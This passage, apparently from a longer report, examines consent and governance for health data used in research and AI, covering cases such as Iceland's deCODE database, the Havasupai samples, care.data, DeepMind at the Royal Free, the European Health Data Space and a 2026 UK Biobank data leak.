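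An opt-out includes everyone who does not object. According to *Questioning the rhetoric of a 'willing population' in Finnish biobanking*, officials and a prominent professor in Finland argued for an opt-out in biobanks, which store blood and tissue, because most Finns were willing to contribute and asking each of them was a bottleneck. Gertz (2004), in *An analysis of the Icelandic Supreme Court judgement*, argues the reverse, that if support is overwhelming, a data holder that asks will lose few people. But most of the people an opt-in loses have not refused, only failed to return the form. Opt-outs can work routinely if people know about them. Copenhagen's hospital biobank tells patients that they can keep their samples out of research, and a national register has existed for this since 2004, according to *Integrative common and rare variant analyses provide insights into the genetic architecture*,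 a study of liver disease that used the samples.

Finally, a holder can de-identify the records without asking patients. This gives the most complete data, because it includes people who are too ill, busy or wary to fill in a consent form. Clayton and colleagues warn that specific consent can make a dataset less representative, since some groups agree less often than others. They add that even complete records have gaps, because doctors and insurers do not treat everyone alike.

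Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 belong to an ethnic minority with good reason to distrust it. If 60% of the majority and 30% of the minority return a consent form, the dataset has 5,400 majority and 300 minority patients, and the minority's share falls from 10% to about 5%. If patients are instead included unless they opt out, and 5% of the majority and 15% of the minority do so, the dataset has 8,550 majority and 850 minority patients, and the minority's share is 9%. A developer would then have almost three times as many minority patients to test a model on, but the hospital would be using the records of people who distrust it and may not have heard that they could object.

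### Iceland's national health database

Iceland tried an opt-out system for its whole population. In 1997 Kári Stefánsson, a founder of the biotechnology company deCODE Genetics, proposed pooling the medical records of all Icelanders, living and dead, and linking them to family trees and DNA samples. According to Gertz, he also drafted a bill for the project. Parliament passed a version of it in December 1998, and in 2000 the government gave deCODE an exclusive 12-year licence. People who gave DNA samples were to give informed consent, but the law presumed consent for the use of medical records unless the patient sent in an opt-out form.

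Icelandic doctors objected that this broke the confidence between them and their patients. Their association hired Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher, who reported in *The DeCODE Proposal* (1998), before the bill passed, that the plan would de-identify the records only by replacing obvious identifiers with a single pseudonym. By December 2002, 20,381 people had opted out, about 7% of the population. Sigurdsson, a campaigner against the database, gives that figure in *Decoding broken promises* and also cites a poll that deCODE paid for in 2000, in which 81% were in favour and 10% opposed.

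Stefánsson and a colleague argued that Iceland's national debate amounted to community consent. A vote in parliament is better than a private deal, but a majority's willingness to share its own records does not show that it may give away everyone else's. It is also hard to tell whether silence means agreement. Lewis remarked in 1999, in *Iceland's public supports database but scientists object*, that the public had agreed or, more accurately, "had failed to disagree".

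The Icelandic Supreme Court case *Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir vs. The State of Iceland* (2003) concerned a man who had died before he could opt out of the database. His daughter Ragnhildur was six when he died in 1991. In 2000 her guardian asked the country's medical director to keep his records out, and the director refused because the law gave relatives no such right. The court agreed that she could not act on her father's behalf, but found that her own privacy was at stake because his records might reveal inherited traits that she shared.

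The judges accepted that nobody could realistically break the encryption of patients' identity numbers. But they pointed out that age, town, marital status, education and occupation, together with a disease, could be enough to identify someone, and the law did not exclude these details. It left the safeguards to committees and licence conditions, which officials could change. The court therefore upheld her claim. In its view, giving records to a private company without explicit consent did not necessarily breach the constitution. Gertz counts only two sentences on consent in the whole judgment and regards this as a missed opportunity. She also wonders how far the reasoning extends, since a daughter shares as many genes with a living father as with a dead one and might claim a veto over his records too.

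The order covered one man's records, and the Act stayed in force until January 2015, according to the statute book (Althingi's *Lög um gagnagrunn á heilbrigðissviði* (1998)), although Gertz describes the ruling as a finding that the law was unconstitutional. The database had stalled before the judgment. Several doctors had said they would not hand over records, and in October 2002 deCODE had indefinitely postponed talks with the country's largest hospital. Icelanders had plenty of notice, but the project lacked the trust of the doctors who held the records, and the law gave people too little control over how their records were used.

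deCODE then did what it had said was unnecessary and asked people. About 155,000 Icelanders, close to half the population, have given samples after signing consent forms, according to *Rare variants with large effects provide functional insights*. This is strong evidence against the claim that asking makes a national resource impossible, though Iceland is small and unusually interested in its ancestry. The volunteers also revealed something about everyone else. In 2013 the company wanted to use family trees to estimate the genetic make-up of 280,000 people who had never agreed to take part, and link the estimates to hospital records. The privacy regulator refused, as Center for Genetics and Society's *Pioneering Icelandic Genetics Company Denied Approval for Data-Mining Plan* (2013) reports.

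### The Havasupai and Arizona State University

Signed consent forms did not prevent a dispute in Arizona. The Havasupai, a small tribe in the Grand Canyon, have a very high rate of diabetes, and from 1990 members gave blood to university researchers in the hope of finding out why. In 2003 they learned that researchers had also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's origins. All three subjects were taboo, and the research on origins produced theories that contradicted the tribe's traditional stories.

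The Havasupai tribe sued in 2004. In April 2010 Arizona State University agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 tribe members and return the blood samples (Mello and Wolf, *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*, 2010). It also agreed to work with the tribe on health, education and economic development (Bloomberg Law, *Settlement Agreement Ends 20-Year Case Over Disputed Use of Tribal Blood Samples*, 2010).

No court decided whether the consent was valid. Some members had signed forms that allowed broad study of their blood, but they said the researchers had told them it was only for diabetes research (Stanford Law School's *DNA Returned To Tribe, Raising Questions About Consent*). The geneticist in charge said she had permission for wider genetic research (New York Times, reposted on the blog Turtle Talk as *NYTs Article on Havasupai Settlement*, 2010). The problem with the form is that both accounts could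 be true, since it allowed broad research but the people who signed it understood it more narrowly.

De-identification would not have addressed the Havasupai's objection, which was to what researchers were studying about the tribe. A paper on the tribe's inbreeding affects its members whether or not it names them, and one member cannot consent for the others. Clayton and colleagues report that some indigenous nations therefore claim authority over data about their members as a group, which adds a collective decision to individual consent.

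### care.data

England's care.data scheme collapsed even though it let patients opt out and had a firm legal basis in a 2012 law that removed the need for their consent. NHS England planned to copy family doctors' records into a national database, link them to hospital records and let approved outsiders use them. In January 2014 the NHS sent every household a leaflet that told people who objected to speak to their doctor's surgery but included no opt-out form. In a BBC poll a few weeks later, fewer than a third of adults remembered receiving it. An opt-out assumes that people who don't object know they can, and most of them apparently didn't.

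NHS England postponed the scheme that February. Newspapers then reported that a society of actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers, had obtained hospital data on 47 million patients from an earlier NHS body. Parliament responded by limiting releases to purposes connected with health care and health promotion. In 2015 the NHS's data centre admitted that it had not acted on the objections of about 700,000 people, partly because its systems could not apply them without also blocking services such as invitations to cancer screening.

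The government closed care.data in July 2016, after Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, recommended a simpler opt-out. Poor notice had caused the first delay, but the failure to honour objections was worse, because it meant that even people who had understood the leaflet and objected had no control. The damage was still evident in 2021, when the NHS tried again to collect family doctors' records. More than a million people opted out in a single month, and the NHS shelved that plan too.

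### DeepMind at the Royal Free

In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave Google's DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind was building Streams, an app that warns doctors when blood tests suggest a sudden loss of kidney function. Streams used a fixed NHS formula and no AI. In 2016 New Scientist revealed the extent of the data, which included HIV status, drug overdoses and abortions.

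The trust relied on implied consent, the principle that patients who come for treatment accept that staff will share their records to treat them. This is reasonable for a nurse reading a chart, but it is a poor justification for giving a company the records of 1.6 million people to test software, since most of them had no kidney injury. In July 2017 the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found that the trust had broken data protection law, mainly because patients had not been told and would not have expected this use. It held the trust responsible, not DeepMind. It did not impose a fine, but it required the trust to commit to changes and commission an audit. A patient later sued Google on behalf of everyone affected, but in December 2024 the Court of Appeal refused to let the claim go ahead because the patients' circumstances varied too much for a single case.

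Besides failing to give patients adequate notice, the trust stretched a permission meant for treatment to cover product testing. DeepMind's project at Moorfields Eye Hospital around the same time drew much less criticism. It did train AI, on about a million scans, and the hospital did not ask each patient. But the scans were de-identified, the project had approval as research and DeepMind announced it publicly.

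### What the law now requires

British law has since become more explicit about broad consent. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* lets people consent to an area of scientific research on four conditions. The consent must meet the ordinary legal definition except that it covers an area of research rather than a specific purpose. It must have been impossible to identify the purposes fully when consent was sought, and seeking consent for the whole area must fit the field's recognised ethical standards. People must also be able to consent to only part of the research, as far as its purposes allow.

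On 18 November 2026 the regulator published its final guidance, ICO's *The research, archiving and statistics provisions* (2026), which explains when consent can cover broader areas of related research. (The Information Commission replaced the ICO in September, but the guidance still carries the old name.) A February draft of one chapter, ICO's *How do the RAS provisions affect the principles and grounds for processing?* (2026), gives more practical detail, advising researchers to name the general areas of research and, where possible, let people choose among them.

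The same draft adds that consent is usually the wrong legal basis for using data in research. Agreeing to take part in a study is an ethical matter and often a legal one, but data protection law separately requires a reason for handling the data. For a university, that reason is normally its public task. If a university relied on consent, it would have to stop using a participant's data, or anonymise them, as soon as that person withdrew, and a university that could not do this is not allowed to rely on consent. Most volunteers probably do not realise that the form they sign is not what makes it lawful to keep their data.

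The rules also give data holders more freedom if they never relied on consent. If a fitness app collects people's pulse readings with their consent, to show them their own progress, the company must ask again before using the readings for research. A hospital that recorded the same readings to treat patients can reuse them for research without asking, provided it has safeguards. England's separate law of confidentiality narrows this gap, because a hospital generally needs official approval to give outsiders identifiable records without consent.

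In the United States, the federal privacy rule for health care does not apply to data that meet its de-identification standard, and the rule on research participants also exempts much clinical data. Researchers who want identifiable data may ask for broad consent, but if a patient refuses, an ethics board cannot later waive consent for that patient's data. A hospital that never asks can still seek a waiver. The European Union has chosen an opt-out for its planned European Health Data Space.

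### What people say they want

The most detailed recent evidence on AI comes from a small study, *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research* (Kuo, O’Hanlon and colleagues, 2026), based on eight online discussion groups with 41 British adults between May and July 2024. The researchers recruited through social media and a national register of people willing to hear about research, and chose participants for variety in age, income, health and ethnicity. Each 90-minute group discussed three imaginary requests. In the first, a university wanted limited data for a cancer project. The second, made during a mental health appointment, was to add broad data to a research database. The third asked parents for a child's data, with a company and other countries involved.

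People were most comfortable with the university's request and most cautious about the one involving a child. The scenarios differed in several ways, so the study cannot show how much of the caution was about children and how much about companies. Participants wanted to know the purpose, who would see the data and when the holder would delete them. They expected regular audits and consequences for breaches, which many regarded as inevitable. They also wanted time to think before signing, a way to withdraw, and the option to share only some of their data. Most accepted company profits if patients benefited too.

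The participants preferred to share small amounts of data for a definite purpose, although some recognised that AI improves with large and varied datasets. Data holders cannot fully satisfy both that preference and the demand for large datasets. The groups were unusual in that 30 of the 41 participants had a chronic illness, 25 had a degree, and all were online and fluent in English. Their caution is notable because many had signed up to hear about research, but Kuo and colleagues suggest that illness may have made them more alert to discrimination.

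Groups like these show how people reason but not how many agree. In a larger but older American survey, researchers telephoned 751 adults in 2010 and asked them about consent. The respondents lived near a planned University of Iowa biobank that would store samples left over from treatment. *Lessons from HeLa Cells* reports that 67% preferred an opt-in, 18% an opt-out and 5% no consent. Broad consent was the most popular choice of scope, at 41%. Respondents were mostly white, female and well off, and they were thinking of a local university, which people tend to trust more than a company. Even so, it makes sense that opt-in and broad consent were both popular, because many people want to be asked, but not about every study.

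### Does consent protect anyone?

Clayton and colleagues describe a worry that consent gives participants little privacy and so can never justify wide sharing by itself. The claim about privacy is largely right. Signing a consent form does not stop anyone from copying a file. Someone who joined a genetic study in 2005 could not have foreseen the attack on published averages that Homer and colleagues described in 2008. People who withdrew from UK Biobank after its 2026 leak could not get back copies that had already leaked.

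The usual reply is that asking still shows respect, but this is a weak defence if asking means only getting a signature, since Havasupai members signed forms and felt betrayed. Their case also supports a stronger defence, which is that consent limits what researchers can do with samples they are allowed to use. Nobody stole or leaked the Havasupai samples, and the researchers could have published the same studies of schizophrenia and inbreeding from a perfectly secure research environment. Security protects participants only from people who break the rules. dbGaP's committees enforce the limits set by consent when they refuse a request.

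Limits on how records may be used also matter when patients never volunteered them. English family doctors complained that researchers had trained Foresight, an AI model, on records released for work on COVID-19. A data holder that relies on an opt-out, or on de-identification alone, has no consent form that defines the permitted uses, so it has to set its own limits and publish them before it shares the data. It also has to act on refusals. Care.data's managers could have kept every record secure and still lost the public's trust, because the NHS had not acted on people's opt-outs.

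## Who should hold the data?

A promise about how health records may be used depends on the organisation that makes it, which can change its leaders, run out of money or be sold. Participants therefore need to know whose interests its leaders must serve, who can remove them, and what happens to the data if the organisation fails. The answers depend largely on the organisation's legal form.

### A company in bankruptcy

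23andMe, an American company, sold about 15 million people DNA tests that reported on their ancestry and health risks. About 80% of customers let the company use their data for research, and in 2018 the drug company GSK invested $300 million in 23andMe as part of a deal to look for new medicines. But most customers never bought anything else after their first test.

Anne Wojcicki, the co-founder and chief executive of 23andMe, controlled 49% of the shareholders' votes. In September 2024 all seven independent directors resigned, citing a disagreement with her over strategy and her voting power. The company filed for bankruptcy in March 2025.

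When 23andMe went bankrupt, it had to raise money for its creditors, and its most valuable asset was its customers' data. The company had disclosed in its privacy policy that it might sell their information in a bankruptcy. The federal health privacy rule did not apply, because 23andMe was neither a health-care provider nor an insurer. California's attorney general urged customers to delete their data, and about 1.9 million people asked the company to do so. More than two dozen states sued, arguing that the company needed each customer's explicit consent to sell genetic data.

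Regeneron, a drug company, won the first auction with a $256 million bid. Wojcicki then offered $305 million, about $20 per customer, through a new non-profit called the TTAM Research Institute, and the court approved the sale in June 2025. TTAM promised to keep the existing privacy policy, continue letting customers delete their data and set up a privacy advisory board.

This was a better result than customers had reason to expect, but they had little influence over it. The court appointed an ombudsman to look after their privacy, but they had no vote on the buyer. They could only delete their data, which does not undo research already done with it. The data went to a non-profit because its founder outbid a drug company, not because the law required it. The Icelandic company deCODE also went bankrupt, in 2009, and the American drug company Amgen bought it three years later. deCODE's volunteers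 at least had a national regulator that could refuse the new owner's plans.

### A charity that owns its data

UK Biobank is also legally a company, but it is a charity with no shareholders. The Charity Commission's *Governing document UK BIOBANK LIMITED* lists the purposes that the company's directors must pursue, which include advancing the health of "human beings", promoting knowledge, and running and safeguarding the collection of data and samples. These purposes rule out selling the collection to enrich anyone. But they make the directors responsible for a cause rather than for the participants, who appear only as the "cohort" that the data describe.

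UK Biobank's participants cannot vote out its directors. That power belongs to the company's members, the Medical Research Council and Wellcome, which paid to set it up. The state also has influence as a funder. Eight government grants supplied £44.2 million of the charity's £76.3 million income in the year to September 2024, according to the Charity Commission's *UK BIOBANK LIMITED*. The charity spent only £30.6 million that year, so insolvency looks unlikely.

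If UK Biobank closed with its debts paid, its assets would normally have to go to another charity with similar aims. If it became insolvent, a liquidator could sell most of its assets to pay creditors, because an English charitable company owns most of its assets outright. Data protection law and the participants' consent would be the main obstacles to selling the data.

Committees do much of the governing at UK Biobank. One oversees researchers' access, another advises on ethics, and others deal with information governance and with audit and risk. After participants' data appeared for sale in China in April 2026, the board set up an Oversight Committee to investigate. The *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) lists its five members. Bernard Taylor, the chair, already chaired the audit and information governance committees. Two others chaired the access and ethics committees, and the remaining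 two were external members of the information governance committee. The charity's general counsel was the secretary.

The committee apologised, took advice from an independent risk expert and made nine recommendations. But one recommendation was a full review of the access procedures, and the chair of the Access Committee helped to write it. The same committee now supervises the changes. The Charity Commission can step in if a charity's trustees commit misconduct, but it does not routinely check how well they run a database. Letting participants elect a few board members would add some outside pressure without changing the organisation's legal form.

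### Trustees for the public or for the participants

In 2003 David Winickoff, a lawyer, and Richard Winickoff, a doctor, proposed a stronger form of protection for biobanks. Companies had begun to collect leftover tissue from American hospitals, and the Winickoffs wanted a charitable trust to hold it instead. Donors would transfer their rights in a sample to a trustee, who would have to use it for the benefit of the public. Donors would also help govern the research.

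A trustee controls property without being free to profit from it, and the trustee's own creditors cannot take it. If a hospital held tissue as a trustee and went bankrupt, a court could appoint a new trustee and the collection would stay together. 23andMe's customers lacked this protection. Donors would still depend on others for enforcement, because in the United States a state's attorney general is usually the one who sues a charitable trustee for breaking the terms.

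More recent proposals for "data trusts" would give the trustee a duty to the people the data describe. The legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence argued in 2019 that people should be able to pool their data rights in a trust of their choice and move to another if they disliked how it was run.

Suppose a company wants to train a model on the records of 50,000 people with a rare kidney disease. The model would mainly help patients diagnosed ten years from now, and there is a small risk of a leak. A charitable trustee could easily approve this, because future patients are part of the public. The trustee of a data trust would have to ask how the 50,000 would benefit, and might insist on cheaper treatment for them or refuse. A data trust would therefore protect participants better, but make the data less of a public good.

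Data trusts also face a legal difficulty, because a trustee must hold property and English courts have been reluctant to treat information as property. Trustees could instead exercise people's legal rights over their data, such as the right to have data erased, but it is unclear how far people can transfer those rights. A programme based at Cambridge has funded a few pilots, including one for family doctors' records, but none has become a large repository.

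### A cooperative that belongs to its members

Researchers in Zurich and Bern founded MIDATA, a non-profit cooperative, in 2015. Anyone can open an account, store health data in it and decide for each project whether researchers may use the data. Account holders can also become members by buying a share. Each member has one vote, however much data they contribute, and members elect the cooperative's leaders and can remove them. If MIDATA closed, account holders could take their data elsewhere.

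In one of its projects, several thousand people in Switzerland used an app to record their pollen allergies for researchers at Bern's university hospital. This research is useful, but it misses patients who would never download an app. Free riding is also a problem, since a new allergy treatment would help people who never joined.

### Data that belong to a people

Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data about their members, lands and cultures. The Havasupai, who objected to research on their tribe's origins, were already a people with their own government, whereas members of a cooperative join individually.

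The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and advocates, published the CARE principles in 2019. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them, and their own institutions should decide who uses the data. Researchers should show how their work supports those peoples' self-determination and should judge harm from their point of view. The Alliance wrote CARE to complement the FAIR principles, which many research funders had adopted. FAIR data are findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, but a repository can meet these principles without giving the people it describes any control over the data.

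The Native BioData Consortium, a non-profit that Indigenous scientists founded in 2018, puts these ideas into practice. It keeps samples and data on the Cheyenne River Sioux reservation in South Dakota, where the tribe has its own laws and courts. By contrast, Arizona State University held the Havasupai samples, so the tribe had to sue to get them back. A tribe that deposits data in dbGaP also gives up some control, because it gets no vote on the committees that decide who can use the data.

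Collective control has drawbacks. The Navajo Nation has had a moratorium on genetic research since 2002, which prevents another Havasupai case but also keeps its members out of the datasets used to develop tests and treatments. Some members may want to take part, and most Native Americans live outside reservations, where a tribal government has much less say. The case for collective control is strong for studies of a tribe's origins but weaker for a scan of one member's broken wrist.

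### Agencies that answer to ministers

Finland has gone furthest with a public agency, Findata, which opened in 2020 under a 2019 law. Findata decides on applications to combine health and social records from different organisations. It is part of the national public health institute but makes its decisions separately. When it grants a permit, it collects the necessary records from the hospitals and registers that hold them, links them, replaces the identifiers with codes and puts the data in a secure research environment.

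Findata, Finland's permit office for health data, does not keep a permanent copy of everyone's records. If the government abolished it, researchers would lose their route to the data, but the hospitals would still have the records. Finnish researchers have complained about its fees and delays, and about security rules that make it hard to work with colleagues abroad. A single permit office saves them from asking each hospital in turn, but leaves them no alternative when it is slow.

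The United Kingdom is building something similar, the Health Data Research Service (HDRS), with up to £600 million from the government and Wellcome. *Health Data Research Service Chair*, a 2025 recruitment pack, describes a government-owned company with the Health Secretary as its shareholder. Its board is meant to be independent, but the chair reports to the health department's top civil servant and through them to ministers. Patients therefore have some influence as voters, which UK Biobank's participants lack. But ministers can change their minds about whom the service is for. Digital Health's *UK should make money from NHS patient data, says health minister* quotes Ahmed, then a health minister, as wanting the data used "for the benefit of the Treasury coffers" as well as patients and citizens.

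In June 2026 the chair, Nicola Blackwood, and the chief executive, Melanie Ivarsson, gave evidence to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Innovation in the NHS* (2026) inquiry. One member asked why HDRS did not simply control all the country's health data. Blackwood replied that the public was rightly uncomfortable with "one single data lake" under one controller, and that newer technology made it unnecessary. HDRS plans to start with the NHS data already in regional secure environments. About 6,000 practices now have legal responsibility for family doctors' records, and whether HDRS should also take this over was still under review.

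HDRS must eventually cover its own costs, and Ivarsson said its charges would cover the full cost of the service. *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), by medConfidential, which campaigns for the privacy of medical records, points out that HDRS has funding for only five years. A service that depends on fees has a reason to favour customers who can pay them. Blackwood also sits on the board of the drug company BioNTech, which she declared to the committee. She is giving up the chair of Genomics England, the state-owned company that sequences patients' genomes, partly to avoid a future conflict of interest.

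medConfidential is not against the service. In medConfidential's *HDRS could be good* (2026), the group argues that research succeeds when it is consensual, safe and transparent, and fails when it loses public confidence. It wants patients to see in the NHS app every project that uses their data.

HDRS had nine staff in June, and Blackwood said of its single point of access, "We have not built it yet". On 6 December HDRS announced £7.2 million for eleven pilot projects. One will link 750,000 heart scans to patients' other records, according to HDRS's *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments* (2026).

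### Which forms have worked at scale

| Form | Whom leaders must serve | Who can remove them | If it fails | Scale so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Shareholders, then creditors in a bankruptcy | Shareholders | Creditors can have the data sold | 23andMe: about 15 million customers |
| Charity | Its stated purposes | Its members, or a regulator after misconduct | Another charity, once creditors are paid | UK Biobank: about 500,000 participants |
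| Charitable trust | The public | A court | A new trustee takes over | Mostly a proposal for health data |
| Data trust | The people described | A court, or people named in the trust's rules | A new trustee takes over | Pilots |
| Cooperative | Its members | Members, with one vote each | Account holders can withdraw their data | MIDATA: thousands of users in its allergy project |
| Public agency | The public, as ministers see it | Ministers | Hospitals and registers keep the data | Findata: national registers for 5.6 million people |

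The governance models that give participants the most power have attracted the fewest participants. Differences in money and legal authority probably explain this better than any flaw in the idea of participant control. 23andMe had investors, UK Biobank had two rich funders before it recruited anyone, and Findata can require hospitals to supply records, whereas MIDATA has to persuade people one at a time.

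Larger data holders can still adopt practices from smaller ones. Blackwood told the Lords that Genomics England had brought participants' views into its decisions up to board level, and that she wanted something similar at HDRS. But participants' views are not votes, and a minister could still overrule them.

### The European Health Data Space

The holder's legal form matters less if someone else decides who uses the data. The EU took this approach when it created the European Health Data Space (EHDS) through *Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). Hospitals, companies and charities will keep their data, but a public body in each country will decide who else may use them.

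Suppose a Danish start-up wants to train a model that predicts breast cancer, using mammograms and later health records from Denmark, Finland and Portugal. It begins with the national catalogues, where holders must describe their datasets and check the descriptions every year. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197* (2025) reproduces much of the final text, which defines holders broadly to include hospitals, insurers, disease registries, research institutes and companies that make medical products or wellness apps. The smallest firms are exempt. Holders must supply data including health records, genomes, trial results and readings from medical devices.

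The start-up then sends one application for all three countries, either to the access body in Denmark or through an EU service. The law firm guide *European Health Data Space Regulation Published* (Arnold & Porter, 2025) gives four months as the time for a decision. Each country's access body may accept a permit from another but does not have to, so the start-up could still get three different answers.

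The access bodies check what the data will be used for. The regulation allows teaching, the improvement of care, and scientific research that benefits patients or the health system. Such research includes product development and the training and testing of AI, so the start-up should qualify. Only public bodies, or others working on their behalf, may use the data for public health monitoring, policymaking and official statistics. Nobody may use the data to set insurance premiums, screen job applicants, advertise, or develop harmful products such as tobacco and weapons. The regulation also bans decisions that harm a person or group on the basis of their health data.

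Once the start-up has its permit, the holders have three months to send the data to the access body, which can extend the deadline by another three. If the decision takes four months, the data could arrive seven to ten months after the application and would still need to be linked and de-identified. Some holders may be able to speed this up. SPMS's *Health data holders and the European Health Data Space (EHDS) regulation* (2025), a leaflet from a Portuguese government body, explains that a holder with its own secure environment can become a "trusted" holder and take on some of the access body's tasks.

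The start-up works in a secure research environment and can take out only anonymous results. It must not try to identify anyone, and must publish its results within 18 months of finishing. If it finds something important about a patient's health, it has to tell the access body, which passes this on to the holder so that the patient can be told, though patients can ask not to know.

A holder cannot refuse to supply data just because the applicant is a competitor, although access bodies must protect the holder's trade secrets. This could open up some of the data that companies now keep to themselves, but Apple's heart recordings may be out of reach because they come from an American study. Fines for breaking the rules can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, according to A&O Shearman's *European Health Data Space Regulation sets requirements for electronic health record systems*.

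Access bodies must publish every application, and every permit or refusal with the reasons for it. They must also report every two years on how long applicants waited. Outsiders could then see how often access bodies refuse and why, which NIH's list of common reasons does not show.

Patients can opt out of secondary use of their data under the EHDS, according to the European Commission's *What is the EHDS Regulation about*. They need not give a reason and can change their minds, but a country may let public bodies use their data despite an opt-out for certain purposes in the public interest.

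Researchers outside the EU can get access only if their country offers EU researchers access on equivalent terms, and Skadden (2025), another law firm, reported in June 2025 that no country had yet qualified. A multinational drug company could probably apply through a European subsidiary, but a university in Kenya does not have one. The EHDS is therefore closer to a club good than to a global public good, at least for now.

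Most of this has not started. Each country must name its access bodies by 26 March 2027, and they will start handling applications on 26 March 2029. Genomes, trial data and research cohorts follow in 2031. (The 2031 date that lawyers' summaries give for scans and test results is for sharing them between clinicians for a patient's care.) Governments spent 2026 preparing. In June, for example, Sweden gave new tasks to its health and welfare board, its e-health agency and its care inspectorate (Regeringen, *Tre myndigheter får nya uppdrag för att förbereda Sveriges arbete med hälsodata*, 2026).

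The regulation will also still allow a hospital to give a company data under a private contract, as the Royal Free did with DeepMind, as long as the hospital obeys data protection law. The access body would not have to approve the deal, and the public might never hear of it.

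## What did the 2026 leak from UK Biobank show?

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to warn that somebody was selling its participants' data on Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. UK Biobank (2026) published its Oversight Committee's account in June. The committee traced the data to hospitals with approved projects, not to a hack of the charity. People at those hospitals had been able to take individual records off the secure platform because nobody checked the files that left it.

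### Three listings

Staff went through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone could already download, but three appeared to offer individual records. Each participant has a different code number in each project, so a screenshot showing a few codes was enough to identify the project.

The first listing described tables covering all 500,000 participants, including their diagnoses. UK Biobank approached the seller as a potential buyer and received screenshots that matched a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The hospital confirmed that a postgraduate who was not registered with UK Biobank had logged in with a colleague's account. Tongji Hospital gave a similar explanation for another listing, blaming a temporary employee.

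Nobody has explained the remaining listing, which offered computer code for extracting protein measurements, along with a screenshot of codes issued to Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. The hospital examined the dataset on offer and said it was not the one it had received. UK Biobank then matched the dataset to a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital, but still doesn't know how the Beijing codes got into the advertisement.

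UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, but this is hard to confirm because sellers on Xianyu deliver files through other channels, such as cloud storage, and could agree a sale there too. At least one seller had real data, since a contractor working for UK Biobank obtained an extract. The committee acknowledges that it relied heavily on the hospitals' own accounts and does not know the sellers' motives. UK Biobank was already paying the contractor to watch the internet for leaks, but the contractor had not found the listings. The committee's independent risk expert thought that UK Biobank might never have found out about them without the tip.

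### A rule that nobody enforced

Since August 2024 the platform had blocked downloads of the files UK Biobank supplied. Researchers could still download files they had made themselves, because they need tables and graphs for their papers. If a user opened the table of diagnoses, deleted a column and saved the rest under a new name, the platform could treat the new file as the user's results and allow the download. UK Biobank's rules forbade this, and users had to complete training, but no person or software checked the file's contents. UK Biobank believes that the people behind all three listings altered and exported the data this way.

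UK Biobank knew its platform lacked an output check. In 2025 it agreed with NHS England and the government not to add family doctors' records until it had one, but it left the data already there without one while it designed an automated system. It estimated that checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. At perhaps £60,000 each, they would cost about £5 million a year, roughly a sixth of what the charity spent in the year to September 2024. That is a lot, but not obviously too much to protect half a million people's records.

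In March 2026, weeks before the tip, *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), by the outside group medConfidential, also described the platform as operating "seemingly without output checking". UK Biobank said that it followed the Five Safes, but it interpreted "safe outputs" as reviewing researchers' publications, which it could do only after the results had left the platform. *Trust without safeguards*, an article in the BMJ, calls UK Biobank an outlier among British data services, which usually have someone other than the researcher review results before release.

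An output check would stop anyone from hiding records simply by renaming a table, but a dishonest user could still hide them in a trained model. The committee is therefore too optimistic in expecting the check to make a repeat impossible.

### Copies outside the platform

An output check does not protect data that researchers already have. Between 2012 and 2024, UK Biobank let researchers on more than 4,000 projects download de-identified records. According to the committee, about 1,500 institutions had permission to download data, and about 700 have not confirmed that they deleted it when their contracts ended. About 200 have exemptions from the newer ban on downloads, typically until the end of 2026. In April 2026, around 1,200 projects were still entitled to keep their copies, and the last of these projects ends in April 2027.

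A university could confirm in good faith that it had deleted everything, unaware that a former student still had a copy on a laptop. UK Biobank's contract allows it to audit institutions, and the committee recommended auditing the riskiest cases. UK Biobank also plans to readmit only institutions that have confirmed deletion for all their finished projects. This puts pressure only on universities that want to return.

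Researchers have also published data by accident. Journals often require them to post the code behind an analysis, and someone who uploads a whole project folder to GitHub, a code-sharing site, may include a file of participants' records. Other people can copy the file before UK Biobank gets it removed. UK Biobank confirmed in March 2026 that data had been exposed this way dozens of times, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute says the data leaked publicly hundreds of times in a year. The two counts may measure different things, but either would be a worse record than three listings. Keeping the data on the platform should largely prevent these accidents, since researchers would have no local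 file to upload.

### Could anyone recognise a participant?

Shortly before the listings came to light, the Guardian tested whether it could find a particular participant in leaked UK Biobank data, with that person's cooperation. Rocher says the test showed that two data points can be enough to identify someone. UK Biobank replies that, in 14 years of sharing data, it knows of no case in which anyone re-identified a participant without their active cooperation.

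Both claims can be true. The test was harmless because the participant consented, but it would still show a real risk if somebody else could have learned the same facts. UK Biobank's record is only partly reassuring, because secret searches, as in NIH's case, would probably go unreported.

A rough calculation shows that an attacker might need only a few facts to identify a participant. The technology minister, Ian Murray, told MPs that the data on sale could include sex and month of birth, according to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026). Participants' birthdays span about 30 years, or 360 months, so about 700 participants share each combination of sex and birth month. Suppose the file also includes the dates of operations, and a neighbour knows that one of the 700 had a hip replacement in March 2015. If one in twenty of the 700 had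 that operation over 15 years, there would be 35 operations, or about one every five months. The neighbour would probably find only one matching record, and could then read every other diagnosis in it.

This works much less well if the neighbour doesn't know whether the person joined UK Biobank. Only about one in fifty Britons of the right age did, so on these assumptions a single matching record would belong to the right person only about one time in ten. A second dated fact, such as another operation, would remove most of the doubt.

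UK Biobank reduces the detail in its data by withholding hospital names, rare occupations and doctors' unedited notes, and by releasing location only on request, usually to the nearest square kilometre. The committee still found a lack of hard evidence on the risk of re-identification and recommended outside research into that risk, including what newer AI models make possible.

### The response

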